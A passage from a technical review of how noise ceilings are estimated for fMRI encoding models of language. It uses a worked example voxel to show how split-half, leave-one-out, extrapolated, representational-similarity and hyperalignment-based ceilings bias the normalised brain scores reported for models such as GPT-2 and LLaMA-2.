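Even with 82 listeners, the largest group in the collection, a perfect model would appear to exceed the ceiling by 16%. About 250 people would have to listen to the same story to bring the gap in this voxel below 0.05. When a study pools stories, as Yin and colleagues do, the resulting map mixes values that are too low by different amounts.

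The gap between the correlation and the corrected ceiling also depends on the voxel. Where the two groups correlate at 0.9, the corrected ceiling is 0.97, only 8% higher, but where they correlate at 0.05, it is 0.31, about six times as high. Most of the cortex responds weakly to a story, so correlations near 0.05 are common, although chance easily distorts estimates that small.

This makes it hard to judge LLaMA-2's 0.146 from a map. If the model scored 0.146 in every voxel of a region where the two groups correlate at 0.2, it would appear from the map to have reached 73% of the ceiling, with little left to explain. The corrected ceiling would be 0.58, and the model would have reached 25% of it.

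### Uses of the uncorrected value

The uncorrected value still correctly measures how well one group of people predicts another, so it is reasonable to compare a model with it, provided the model and the group predict the same target. In the example voxel, the language model predicts group B's average slightly better (0.52) than the nine listeners in group A do (0.50).

The language model's score can also be converted into a number of listeners. The squared correlation between the model's predictions and the signal is 0.36/0.67, or 0.54. An average of k listeners has a squared correlation of k/(k + 9) with the signal, which equals 0.54 when k is about 10.6. So the language model predicts this voxel about as well as the average of ten or eleven other listeners would. That is impressive for a model trained without brain data, but the average of a larger group would predict the signal better,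 and a perfect model would do better than any group.

Researchers can also use the value to rank voxels. The corrected ceiling, √(2r/(1 + r)), rises with the split-half correlation r, so the correction doesn't change the order of the one-voxel values. Anyone who wants only the most reliable quarter of the brain can leave it out. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024) selected voxels this way with their many-voxel map and kept 6,468, split almost evenly between the hemispheres. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), they again kept the 25% of voxels with the highest correlations between subjects. They followed a language model through its training, and it began to predict the left hemisphere better than the right at about the stage when it learned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. An advantage of choosing voxels by how well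 people predict each other is that no language model influences the choice.

Dividing by the uncorrected value is riskier, but the direction of the error can sometimes be worked out. In the 2024 study, larger language models predicted the left hemisphere increasingly better than the right. The two-group correlations suggested that the left hemisphere gives cleaner recordings, so Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier tested whether this alone explained the trend by dividing each voxel's score by its two-group correlation. The left-right difference still grew with model size. The missing corrections inflate scores most in less reliable voxels, so here they inflate scores more on the right than on the left. This error should have worked against the finding, which makes the finding more believable.

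Such rankings and comparisons hold only within one set of listeners. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier repeated their analysis with 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers and found lower two-group correlations than in English. The smaller samples would cause some of that drop even if the recordings were equally good. With the same signal and noise, the example voxel would give a correlation of 0.73 with 49 listeners, 0.66 with 35 and 0.61 with 28.

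## Predicting one subject from the others

In higher-level brain areas such as those for language, averaging responses across listeners can cancel signals that everyone has, because the voxels carrying them sit in slightly different places in different brains. Maier and colleagues give this as a reason to fit a separate encoding model to each person. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) fitted one to each of 304 listeners from the Narratives collection in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, using the activations of GPT-2's eighth layer.

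Each of these models predicts one person's unaveraged recording, so its limit is the single-subject ceiling, which is 0.32 for the example voxel. When a person hears a story only once, researchers have to estimate that ceiling from the other listeners' recordings.

### Correlating one subject with the average of the rest

The simplest estimate is the leave-one-out correlation, also called the intersubject correlation. It is the correlation over time between one subject's responses and the average responses of all the others, averaged over every choice of subject. In the Narratives collection, for example, it is 0.55 for early auditory cortex.

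With n subjects who share the same signal, it equals

S / (√(S + N) × √(S + N/(n − 1)))

For the example voxel, the average of the other seventeen people has a variance of 1 + 9/17, or 1.53. The leave-one-out correlation is therefore 1 / (√10 × √1.53), or 0.26, compared with a true ceiling of 0.32. It is lower because the average, which stands in for the perfect model, still contains some noise. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a comparison of neural networks with people's judgements of images, uses the leave-one-out value as a lower bound on the ceiling, because the true model should be at least as accurate.

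Dividing 0.26 by the group-average ceiling of the seventeen predicting people, which is √(1/1.53), or 0.81, gives the correct ceiling of 0.32. Taking the square root of 0.26, as with split halves, would give 0.51, which is far too high. Researchers can estimate the 0.81 from the same recordings with the across-trial variance method. The correction assumes that everyone has the same signal, and it needs care in weak voxels, where the estimate of the group-average ceiling is uncertain.

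Without the correction, the error is largest in those weak voxels. If the noise variance were 99 instead of 9, the true ceiling would be 0.10, but the ceiling estimated by predicting the eighteenth person from the other seventeen would be only 0.04. A perfect model would then score more than two and a half times the estimated ceiling.

The uncorrected value has the advantage of involving no square root, so negative results don't have to be set to zero. In a voxel without signal, its estimates average about zero, whereas the split-half method gives such voxels a positive ceiling on average.

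### Keeping the subject in the average

Some researchers correlate each subject with the average of everyone, including that subject. This looks like a harmless shortcut, but part of the subject's own noise is now on both sides of the comparison. The correlation becomes

√((S + N/n) / (S + N))

which is √(1.5/10), or 0.39, for the example voxel. That is above the true ceiling. A voxel with no signal at all would get √(1/18), or 0.24, simply because each person makes up one eighteenth of the average.

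The table shows both calculations for the example voxel with different numbers of subjects.

| Subjects | Leave-one-out correlation | Subject kept in the average | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 36 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 82 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The choice of estimate hardly matters with 82 people, but with five, one estimate is three times the other. The same model can then look excellent or mediocre depending on which one a study reports. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reports brain scores as a percentage of the higher of two estimates based on intersubject correlation. This is cautious because a ceiling that is too high makes a model look worse than it is. The study also squares the ceiling before dividing shares of variance by it, which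 keeps the units consistent.

### Fitting a regression to the average

Caucheteux and colleagues add a regression to the leave-one-out comparison. For each listener, they average the responses of everyone else who heard the same stories and use that average in the ridge regression in place of GPT-2's activations. They fit the regression on four fifths of the recording and test it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every fifth. They leave out the delayed copies, which aren't needed to predict one brain's responses from those of others.

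Their highest brain score was 0.23, in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain that is important for understanding speech. They report this as 60% of the maximum, which implies a ceiling of about 0.38. They call this ceiling "one possible upper bound", but its predictor is still noisy. If the regression did no better than a plain leave-one-out correlation with seventeen other listeners, the measured 0.38 would correspond to a true ceiling of about 0.43, and the model would have reached about 54% of it. The error is modest because the signal in this region is strong.

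The regression makes the size of the error harder to judge. The paper's formula uses the whole averaged brain as the predictor, so neighbouring voxels can raise the ceiling and overfitting can lower it, as with two groups. Caucheteux and colleagues also compress GPT-2's 768 activations into 20 components before fitting, and they report using the same settings for the ceiling. If that includes the compression, only 20 numbers represent the activity of the entire cortex at each moment, which would lose much of what is specific to one voxel and lower the ceiling further.

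In *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022), Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues used nearly the same method to evaluate wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from raw sound instead of text. They computed the ceiling from 290 listeners in the Narratives collection.

| Region | Ceiling | Score of wav2vec 2.0 | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voxels | 0.117 | 0.025 | 19% |
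| Heschl's gyrus (early auditory cortex) | 0.287 | 0.214 | 74% |
| Superior temporal sulcus | 0.196 | 0.063 | 31% |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 0.149 | 0.034 | 23% |
| Motor areas | 0.094 | 0.013 | 14% |

Millet and colleagues divide each voxel's score by its ceiling before averaging, so the last column differs slightly from the ratio of the other two.

The model comes closest to the ceiling in early auditory cortex, as expected for a model of sound. Noise in the predictor should lower the ceiling most where the signal is weakest, so the 14% and 23% are probably more inflated than the 74%. Correcting the ceiling would then widen the gap between auditory cortex and the other regions, which supports the main pattern in the table.

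The ceiling of 0.287 in Heschl's gyrus is well below the intersubject correlations of 0.55 and 0.49 that Nastase and colleagues found for early auditory cortex in the same collection. This may be because Millet and colleagues used recordings without spatial smoothing and averaged the results of many separate voxels, some of them poor. Having to learn the regression weights from a limited recording could also lower their ceiling. Choices in the analysis can change the ceiling for the same people and stories by nearly a factor of two.

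### Predicting from the others' voxels

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, introduced a more elaborate method, leave-one-out prediction. They compared 43 language models with three datasets: fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, fMRI recordings of people listening to stories of about five minutes, and recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain. They wanted a ceiling that reflects how well the best possible model of an average person could predict an individual.

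The method has four steps:

1. Choose one subject as the target.
2. Choose k of the remaining subjects and fit a linear regression that predicts each of the target's voxels from the voxels of those k people.
3. Correlate the predictions with the target's responses to stimuli held out from the fit.
4. Repeat with different values of k, and fit a curve through the results.

The curve is

correlation(k) = v × (1 − exp(−k/t))

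where v is the value at which the curve levels off and t sets how quickly it gets there. The fitted v is the ceiling, an estimate of how well infinitely many people would predict the target.

Both parts of this method address weaknesses of the leave-one-out correlation. The regression can find the relevant signal anywhere in the other people's brains, so voxels no longer need to match by position. It also resembles the way researchers fit a language model to the brain. The extrapolation to infinitely many people is meant to remove the noise that remains in any finite group of predictors. Schrimpf and colleagues say it gives the most conservative estimate, presumably because a higher ceiling is harder for a model to reach.

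They obtained ceilings of 0.32 for the passages, 0.20 for the stories and 0.17 for the electrodes. For comparison, they cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings of cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys looking at images. They suggest that such high reliability may not be achievable for language, because how people process a sentence probably depends on much besides the sentence itself.

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, give more detail about the 0.32. The passages came from two experiments with 627 sentences in total. Ten people took part in at least one experiment, and the ceiling comes from the five who completed both. The researchers first averaged each person's responses over three readings of every sentence. They then predicted each person's responses from those of up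 to four others, extrapolated, and combined the voxels' ceilings into a single number. It matches the example voxel's single-subject ceiling only by coincidence.

This ceiling matters because Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language model, GPT-2 XL, reached nearly 100% of it. But it is estimated from a curve fitted to at most four points, and each target subject has only one possible set of four predictors.

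Overfitting may also have affected those points. Each participant contributed about 1,355 voxels from the language areas, so four people supply about 5,400 predictors, while training on 80% of the sentences would give the regression about 500 examples. Each added person brings more signal but also about 1,355 more weights to estimate. The correlations could stop rising with k because the regression overfits, even if data from more people would in principle help.

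### Testing the extrapolation

The example voxel shows what the curve does even without overfitting. Suppose that each predicting person contributes one voxel, with the same signal and the same amount of noise. The best regression then gives everyone equal weight, which amounts to averaging them. The correlation between the average of k people and the target is

√(S/(S + N)) × √(k / (k + N/S))

or 0.32 × √(k/(k + 9)). The next table compares this with an exponential curve fitted by least squares to the values for one to nine people.

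| Predicting people | True correlation | Fitted exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 17 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Infinitely many | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The exponential levels off at about 0.22, roughly a third below the true ceiling, so a perfect model would appear to reach 146% of the estimated ceiling. This estimate for infinitely many people is even slightly lower than the correlation obtained by predicting from nine.

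The fitted curve levels off too early because, in an exponential, each additional person closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Averaging k people reduces the noise variance as 1/k, so when k is large the gap also shrinks as 1/k, and doubling the number of people only halves it. Going from nine people to a hundred would raise the true correlation from 0.22 to 0.30, but the fitted curve has almost stopped rising by nine.

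The extrapolated ceiling is less accurate with fewer subjects. With five subjects, and therefore at most four predictors, the exponential levels off at 0.18, and a perfect model would appear to reach about 175% of the ceiling. With all eighteen, it levels off at 0.24, and the model's apparent score would be 130%. In this example, the extrapolated ceiling is too low, which favours the model.

Real regressions can use many voxels from each person, which helps. If each person contributed ten voxels with the same signal and independent noise, four predictors would be enough for the exponential to level off at 0.28. A perfect model would then reach 113% of the ceiling. How close real data come to this depends on how much noise neighbouring voxels share and how badly the regression overfits, so the example can't show how far off the published 0.32 is, but it gives a reason to suspect that the true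 value is higher. Maier and colleagues likewise conclude, from mathematical analysis, simulations and comparisons with real recordings, that existing methods underestimate the ceiling in various settings.

For simple averages a better curve is available. Squaring the formula above and turning it upside down gives, for the example voxel,

1 / correlation² = 10 + 90/k

This is a straight line when plotted against 1/k. Its value at 1/k = 0 is 10, and the square root of 1/10 is the true ceiling of 0.32. Two exact points, such as 100 for one person and 20 for nine, would be enough to find the ceiling. The method is less reliable with noisy data, because inverting a correlation near zero gives a very large number. It also assumes that all subjects share the same signal.

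The sentence data also allow a direct check, because each participant read every sentence three times, in separate scanning sessions. Researchers could estimate the noise from the differences between one person's responses to the same sentence. That would give a ceiling for each participant without other people's data or extrapolation. It would also count a person's own reproducible responses as signal, which is appropriate when the encoding model is fitted to that person.

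### Predicting from one other person

Some researchers skip the extrapolation and predict each subject from one other subject at a time. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, estimated ceilings this way from recordings of eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter book, one word every half second. They used the ceiling only to discard noisy voxels, keeping those with a ceiling above 0.05.

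The true single-subject ceiling is the square root of the one-to-one correlation, so the example voxel's correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a ceiling of 0.32. If the regression predicts about as well as a plain correlation between matching voxels, the cut-off of 0.05 corresponds to a true ceiling of 0.22. The cut-off is therefore a reasonable way to select voxels, but dividing brain scores by the same values would greatly inflate the scores.

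*Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022) applies the one-to-one method to a different kind of score, based on whether a prediction for twenty consecutive images matches the right stretch of the recording better than a wrong one. The researchers predicted each of eight subjects from each of the other seven and found an average ceiling of 0.61 across the 56 pairs. Models trained to summarise books scored 0.60, which the researchers report as 98% of the ceiling.

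Guessing would score 0.5 on this test. The models scored 0.10 above chance, about 91% of the 0.11 achieved by predicting from another person's brain. That 0.61 score is based on one other person's noisy recording, so a perfect model should be able to exceed it. The result shows that the language models predict a person's brain about as well as another person's brain does, which is a weaker claim than saying they nearly reach the limit of the data.

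### Bounds in representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares a model with the brain without fitting a regression. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how much the brain's two response patterns differ, for instance as one minus the correlation between the patterns across voxels. With 92 images, this gives 92 × 91 / 2, or 4,186, dissimilarities. They calculate dissimilarities for the same pairs from the model's activations and correlate the two lists. Because each entry refers to a pair of stimuli, researchers don't need to match voxels between people, or between a brain and a model. Schrimpf and colleagues used a measure of this kind to check that their results did not depend on the regression.

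Researchers usually report the ceiling for this analysis as a range. The lower bound is the leave-one-out correlation between each person's list of dissimilarities and the average list of the others. The upper bound is the same correlation with that person included in the average.

No model can beat the upper bound. If every person's list is rescaled to have a mean of zero and the same variance, a model's average correlation with the lists is proportional to its correlation with their average. The average list, or a rescaled copy of it, therefore scores higher than any other. Even the true list scores lower on these data, because the average list contains some of these people's noise.

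The argument works because the model makes a single list of predictions for everyone. An encoding model with separate weights for each person can make different predictions for different people, so it could in principle exceed the bound by predicting signals specific to each person. For encoding models, the upper bound is reliable only if people's signals are nearly the same.

If a model's score lies between the two bounds, the data can't distinguish it from the true model. This is weaker evidence for the model when the bounds are far apart. In the example voxel, the bounds with eighteen people would be 0.26 and 0.39, so a model well short of perfect could still fall between them.

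The range and the score also have to describe the same data. If researchers compare a model with brain data averaged over people, bounds based on the variation between people do not apply.

For the example voxel, the bounds for predicting one person are 0.26 and 0.39, while the ceiling for predicting the average response of all eighteen people is 0.82. A model that correlates at 0.30 with the average has reached only 37% of that ceiling, but it would seem as good as any model could be if judged by the single-person bounds. A model that correlates at 0.5 with the average would seem to beat the upper bound, but would have reached only 61% of the ceiling.

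A ceiling therefore applies only to the kind of response it was estimated for, including the number of people and repetitions averaged. Kauf and colleagues' ceiling of 0.32 is for one person's responses averaged over three readings. It would be too high for a single reading and too low for an average over all five participants.

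## When subjects' brains respond differently

The example so far assumed that all eighteen people had the same signal in the voxel, so any disagreement between them had to be noise. Real people also differ in ways that would recur at every hearing. Maier and colleagues wrote down a general model of brain recordings that allows for such differences, worked out what each of the usual estimators measures in that model, and found that most of them give values that are too low.

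### Signals as mixtures

In their model, a stimulus evokes a set of latent signals, which are time courses of activity that researchers can't observe directly. One might follow the loudness of the narrator's voice and another the tension of the plot. A voxel's response is a weighted sum of these, plus noise:

response = constant + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + noise

Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the latent signals, which are the same for everyone. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on give the strength of each latent signal in one voxel of one person, and they may differ between people. A negative weight means the voxel's response falls when the latent signal rises.

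We can always choose the latent signals so that each has a variance of 1 and they are uncorrelated over time. The variance of a voxel's signal is then the sum of its squared weights, and the covariance between two people's signals is the sum, over the latent signals, of the products of their weights.

Encoding models make the same assumption. They use one set of language model activations for all listeners and fit each person's weights with a separate regression.

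If everyone has the same weights, the results of the earlier sections hold. Repeated recordings of one person can come close to having equal weights, but recordings of different people generally don't. The personal memories that Nastase and colleagues describe also fit the model, as latent signals with a weight of zero in everyone but one listener.

### What averaging removes

In a simple example, a voxel has two latent signals and no noise. Half of the subjects have weights of (0.71, 0.71) on these signals, and the other half have weights of (0.71, −0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded. Each subject's signal has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Because there is no noise, a model that contains both latent signals predicts every subject perfectly, and the single-subject ceiling is 1.

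Averaging across subjects leaves only the first latent signal, because its weights agree and stay at 0.71 while the second signal's weights cancel. A model that lacks the second signal still correlates perfectly with the group average and reaches the group-average ceiling, which is also 1. Fitted to one subject at a time, the same model would score 0.71 and explain half the variance, because the second signal is as strong as the first in every subject's brain.

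Adding more subjects would not recover the lost signal. The group-average ceiling is correct in this case, but it applies to a simpler response than any individual's. This matters for studies that fit language models to averaged responses, such as those by Yin and colleagues and by Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier.

The usual estimates of the group-average ceiling have a smaller problem of their own. Write W for the sum of the squared average weights, which is the signal variance of the group average. Write D for the variance of the weights across people, summed over the latent signals, and N for the noise variance in one recording. With n people,

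true ceiling² = W / (W + N/n)

estimated ceiling² = (W − D/(n − 1)) / (W + N/n)

The across-trial variance method produces the second formula because it counts disagreement caused by differences in people's weights as noise. The split-half method instead loses signal because the two halves contain different people, so their average weights differ and they share less signal than the full average contains. Maier and colleagues prove that this loss, averaged over all possible splits, is also exactly D/(n − 1).

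The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the noise-free voxel, W and D are both 0.5, and with eighteen people the estimated ceiling is √(16/17), or 0.97, instead of 1. With four people it is 0.82.

Correcting for D is impossible when each person has heard the story only once, because noise and differences in weights both appear as disagreement between people. Two recordings per person make it possible to separate them, because a person's weights should be much the same both times, while the noise will differ.

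### The cosine in the single-subject ceiling

The error for individual people is larger, and adding subjects does not remove it. In the noise-free voxel, the true ceiling is 1, but one person's response has a correlation of only 0.71 with the average of many others, because that average contains only one of the person's two latent signals.

In general, as the number of subjects grows, the leave-one-out correlation approaches

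true single-subject ceiling × cos(w, w̄)

where w is the list of the person's weights, w̄ is the list of average weights, and

cos(w, w̄) = Σ w_k w̄_k / √(Σ w_k² × Σ w̄_k²)

The cosine measures how closely the proportions of two lists match. It is 1 if the person mixes the latent signals in the same ratio as the average, even if all the person's weights are twice as large, and 0 if the two lists of weights are orthogonal.

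Noise makes the problem worse. If the example voxel is measured in nine people of each kind, each with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9, the true single-subject ceiling is still 0.32.

| Subjects | Leave-one-out correlation | Subject kept in the average | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 36 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 82 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
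| Unlimited | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

When everyone shared one signal, the leave-one-out correlation with eighteen people was 0.26, and dividing it by the group-average ceiling of the other seventeen gave the correct 0.32. Here the same correction gives only 0.21. The correction removes the effect of noise in the average but not the cosine, so a perfect model would seem to reach 150% of the corrected ceiling.

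The third column, which some researchers use as an upper bound, can fall below the true ceiling when subjects' brains respond differently. The person's own noise in the average still raises the value, but its share shrinks as the group grows, while the cosine doesn't change. In this voxel, the value equals the true ceiling at eighteen subjects and is lower than it in any larger group. In less noisy voxels, the two are equal at a smaller group size, such as eight subjects when the noise variance is 4.

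The upper bound can fail for a person whose recording has unusually little noise, even when everyone has the same signal. Suppose one listener in the original example voxel lies very still and has a noise variance of 3, while the group's average is 9. That listener's true ceiling is 0.50, but correlating their recording with the average of all eighteen gives only 0.48. Maier and colleagues show that this correlation can be trusted as an upper bound only if the person's noise variance is at least half the group's average.

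### What a fitted regression can recover

Leave-one-out prediction can in principle avoid the cosine, because a regression can give the other people unequal weights. With one person of each kind as predictors in the noise-free voxel, the sum of their responses contains only the first latent signal and the difference contains only the second, so a regression can rebuild any mixture of the two. It would predict every left-out person perfectly, while simple averaging reaches only 0.71.

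Maier and colleagues describe the general result geometrically. Treat each recording of T time points as an arrow in a space with T dimensions. With plenty of data, the regression finds the point closest to the target among all the weighted sums of the predictors, and the estimate equals

true single-subject ceiling × cos(α)

where α is the angle between the person's signal and the space that the predictors span. If the signal lies within that space, the angle is zero and the estimate is exact.

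The angle stays above zero for two reasons. The predictors are noisy, so the space they span is only approximately right. The person being predicted may also have a signal that no combination of the other subjects' signals contains, such as one from a private memory. Adding predicting subjects reduces the first problem and may reduce the second, because each new subject brings another mixture of the latent signals.

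In the noisy version of the mixed voxel, an ideal regression for a left-out person would ignore the nine people of the opposite kind and average the eight of the same kind. The resulting ceiling estimate is 0.22, compared with 0.15 from the plain leave-one-out correlation. The regression's estimate would rise to 0.29 with 82 subjects and approach the correct value of 0.32 as the number of subjects grew without limit.

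A real regression has to learn from a limited recording which subjects to ignore, so overfitting limits what it can recover. With sixteen subjects and 327 voxels each, the other fifteen subjects supply 4,905 predictors for every target, while a 48-minute film supplies fewer than 2,000 time points. The exponential curve used to extrapolate to more subjects does not account for this overfitting.

### Tests on simulated and real recordings

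Maier and colleagues checked their formulas on three public datasets and on artificial data built to resemble each of them.

| Dataset | Recordings | Units analysed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS fMRI | 12 repetitions, one person | 1,049 voxels in primary visual cortex | 100 images |
| THINGS EEG | 80 repetitions, one person | 1,700 pairs of scalp channel and moment | 200 images |
| *Sherlock* | 16 people, one viewing each | 296 voxels in primary visual cortex, 327 in inferior temporal cortex | 1,976 time points |

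THINGS is a collection of photographs of objects, and EEG (electroencephalography) records electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers also cut the recordings for *Sherlock*, a television episode, into windows of different lengths.

The artificial brains were ten-by-ten grids of voxels. Each latent signal was strongest at one point on the grid and faded with distance. The researchers kept these points fixed to imitate repeated recordings of one person. To imitate different people, they moved every point at random in each recording, by up to five voxels in each direction. They then added two kinds of noise: time courses unique to each recording, and random fluctuations that varied in strength from voxel to voxel. They knew the true ceilings because they had simulated the data.

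With fixed weights, the across-trial variance and split-half estimates matched the true group-average ceiling, except for the upward bias in weak voxels with few recordings. A subject's correlation with the group average approached the single-subject ceiling from below when that subject was left out of the average (leave-one-out), and from above when they were included. The THINGS recordings showed the same pattern.

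When the weights varied between recordings, the group-average estimates were too low by an amount that shrank as 1/n. The two single-subject correlations converged to the same value below the true ceiling, and the supposed upper bound fell below it with about eight or more subjects. The podcast dataset has eight listeners and each Narratives story has at least sixteen, so both are around or above that size.

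Leave-one-out prediction gave higher values than leave-one-out correlation for the *Sherlock* film in both brain regions. Differences between the viewers' weights could explain this, but so could noise reduction, because a regression that combines many neighbouring voxels averages out noise, which would raise its score even if everyone had the same weights. In the artificial data, where the true ceiling was known, leave-one-out prediction levelled off far below it. The researchers did not run it on the THINGS data, which have too few images to fit the regression.

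These simulations confirm the algebra, but they can't show how much real people differ, because the researchers generated the data from the same equations they were testing. The simulated shifts were also large, up to five voxels on a grid ten voxels wide. Maier and colleagues point out that many combinations of settings reproduce the curves from the real recordings but imply different true ceilings. For the film, the true group-average ceiling could lie anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1.

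All three datasets are visual or audiovisual, whereas the ten papers that Maier and colleagues list as using leave-one-out prediction all study language. Maier and colleagues expect people to differ most in the language areas, so the bias could well be larger there, but nobody has measured it with this framework.

### Choosing an estimator

The researchers' recommendations depend on what the model has to predict and on whether the recordings share one signal.

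| | Predicting an average | Predicting one recording |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal in every recording | Across-trial variance, which is accurate if the recordings are long | Leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound; correlation with the subject kept in the average as an upper bound |
| Signals differ | Across-trial variance, as a lower bound | The highest of several estimates, as a lower bound |

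For the last case, they suggest computing the leave-one-out correlation, the leave-one-out prediction, and simpler versions of that prediction for each voxel. One version predicts a voxel only from the same voxel in the other people, and another uses only the average of the others. These versions have fewer predictors, so they overfit less, but they can't use other voxels when the same voxel in other people lacks the signal. Each estimate tends to fall below the true ceiling, so the highest is the closest.

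Each estimate fluctuates by chance, so choosing the highest one and reporting its value from the same data would favour estimates that came out too high. Researchers should therefore choose it on one part of the data and compute the final estimate on another.

Recording the same person twice avoids much of the difficulty, because the person's weights are the same in both recordings. Nastase and colleagues point out that this method still misses personal reactions whose timing changes from one hearing to the next.

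The right ceiling also depends on the question. Repeatable responses that are specific to one person count as signal for a model fitted to that person. But a test of whether a model captures what human brains have in common should count only the latent signals that most people share. Maier and colleagues note that this restriction would lower the true ceiling, though the estimates would still be too low, because people mix even the shared signals differently.

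### Matching brains by anatomy or by function

Part of the difference in weights comes from the way researchers match voxels between people. The usual method is anatomical alignment, in which software matches each brain to a template by shape, for instance by lining up the folds of the cortex. Researchers aligned the *Sherlock* data this way. But two people's brains can carry the same information in different fine-grained patterns within the same fold.

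*Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* shows how much this can matter for classifiers trained on brain activity during finger movements. A classifier trained on a person's own data was right 94.7% of the time, and 94.0% after that person's brain was warped onto the template. A classifier trained on other people's data was right only 46.0% of the time. Warping lost almost none of the information in each brain, but that information was not in matching voxels across people.

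Functional alignment matches voxels across brains by their responses instead of their positions. Suppose the noise-free voxel has a neighbour. In half of the people, the first voxel has weights (0.71, 0.71) on the two latent signals and the second has (0.71, −0.71). In the other half, the two are swapped. Matching by position gives a leave-one-out correlation of 0.71 for each voxel. Swapping the voxels back in one half of the brains raises the correlation to 1, and the group average then keeps both latent signals.

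The best-known version is hyperalignment. Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, applied it to recordings of eighteen people watching 63 minutes of a nature documentary. The procedure treats the responses of neighbouring points on the cortex at one moment of the film as a single point in a space with one dimension per cortical point. It works as follows:

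1. Take one person's responses as the reference.
2. Rotate a second person's responses so that they lie as close as possible to the reference at every moment of the film.
3. Average the two to get a new reference, and continue through the rest of the group.
4. Go through everyone again, aligning each person to the resulting group average.

The rotations leave the distances between a person's response patterns unchanged, so they rearrange information without adding any. Van Uden and colleagues computed the rotations separately in overlapping discs about 20 millimetres in radius, so that each voxel could be combined only with nearby voxels, and then combined the discs into one map of the cortex.

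Averaged over the whole cortex, the leave-one-out correlation was 0.077 after anatomical alignment and 0.151 after hyperalignment. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) report in *Hyperalignment* that the correlation also nearly doubled for another film. If researchers used this correlation as a noise ceiling, a model that scored 0.06 on the same recordings would reach 78% of the ceiling after anatomical alignment but 40% after hyperalignment.

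After hyperalignment, each unit is a weighted mixture of nearby points, and mixing can average out some noise, as smoothing does. This may account for part of the rise from 0.077 to 0.151, so the higher value is not simply a more accurate ceiling for the original voxels. A ceiling for aligned data applies only to models tested on the aligned data.

The target can stay in its original form. To predict a left-out person's responses, Van Uden and colleagues mapped the other seventeen people's responses onto that person's brain and left the person's own test data unchanged. They averaged the mapped responses and trained an encoding model to predict the average from the meanings of words describing the film. At the best-predicted points, this model scored 0.135 on the left-out person, compared with 0.124 for a model trained on that person's own recordings and 0.120 for one trained on the anatomically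 aligned average of the others.

The scores were close, but the anatomically aligned model was much less precise about location. Its prediction for one point on the cortex fitted points up to 12 millimetres away almost as well. Averaging had kept what neighbouring points have in common and blurred the rest.

Hyperalignment is a fitted map, so it can overfit. A disc contains about 610 cortical points, and a rotation in 610 dimensions has about 186,000 free parameters. Even pure noise would partly line up on the data used to find the rotations, so a ceiling measured on those data would be too high. Haxby and colleagues insist on testing with separate data. Van Uden and colleagues learned the rotations from three scanning runs and measured the correlations in the fourth.

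Still, a rotation is much more constrained than the free regression in leave-one-out prediction, and Haxby and colleagues found that methods that mostly preserve the distances between patterns generalise better to new data. For estimating ceilings, functional alignment is more flexible than a plain average but less flexible than a free regression. Maier and colleagues did not try it on the film data, so we don't know how much of the gap it would close there.

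Functional alignment usually needs people to have met the same stimuli. *MindAligner* (2025), a method for reconstructing what people saw from their brain activity, tries to avoid this requirement for image datasets. The requirement is less of a burden for noise ceilings, because any comparison between people needs a common stimulus anyway, but there must be enough shared material to learn the alignment as well as test it. The material should also be varied, since Haxby and colleagues report that alignments learned from films carry over to other experiments, while those learned from a narrow set of stimuli do so poorly.

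Other methods, such as the shared response model in the software package *BrainIAK*, combine alignment with compression. This model describes everyone's data with a small number of common time courses and a separate map for each person, much like the latent signals and weights above. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* uses such a model, fitted separately for each person, as the noise ceiling for brain responses to written sentences. The ceiling then allows for people's different weights, but only for as many latent signals as the model includes.

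How much this leaves out depends on how many signals people share. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, looked for shared signals in responses to thousands of photographs. They rotated one person's responses to match another's, then measured on new images how much variance the two shared along each dimension, from strongest to weakest. They found shared signals along many dimensions, and the number they could detect was limited by how many images everyone had seen. When they aligned the brains by anatomy alone, they could detect no shared signals beyond about the tenth dimension.

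However, each of the weaker dimensions carries little variance. In one subject's data, the variance fell roughly as the dimension's rank to the power of −1.6. If that pattern held from the first dimension onward, the first ten would contain about four fifths of the variance, and a ceiling that missed all the later ones would be about a tenth too low.

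## Dividing a score by the ceiling, and scores above it

After estimating a ceiling, researchers usually divide a model's score by it. The result, the normalised brain score, is a fraction of the best score available, which puts noisy and clean voxels on the same scale.

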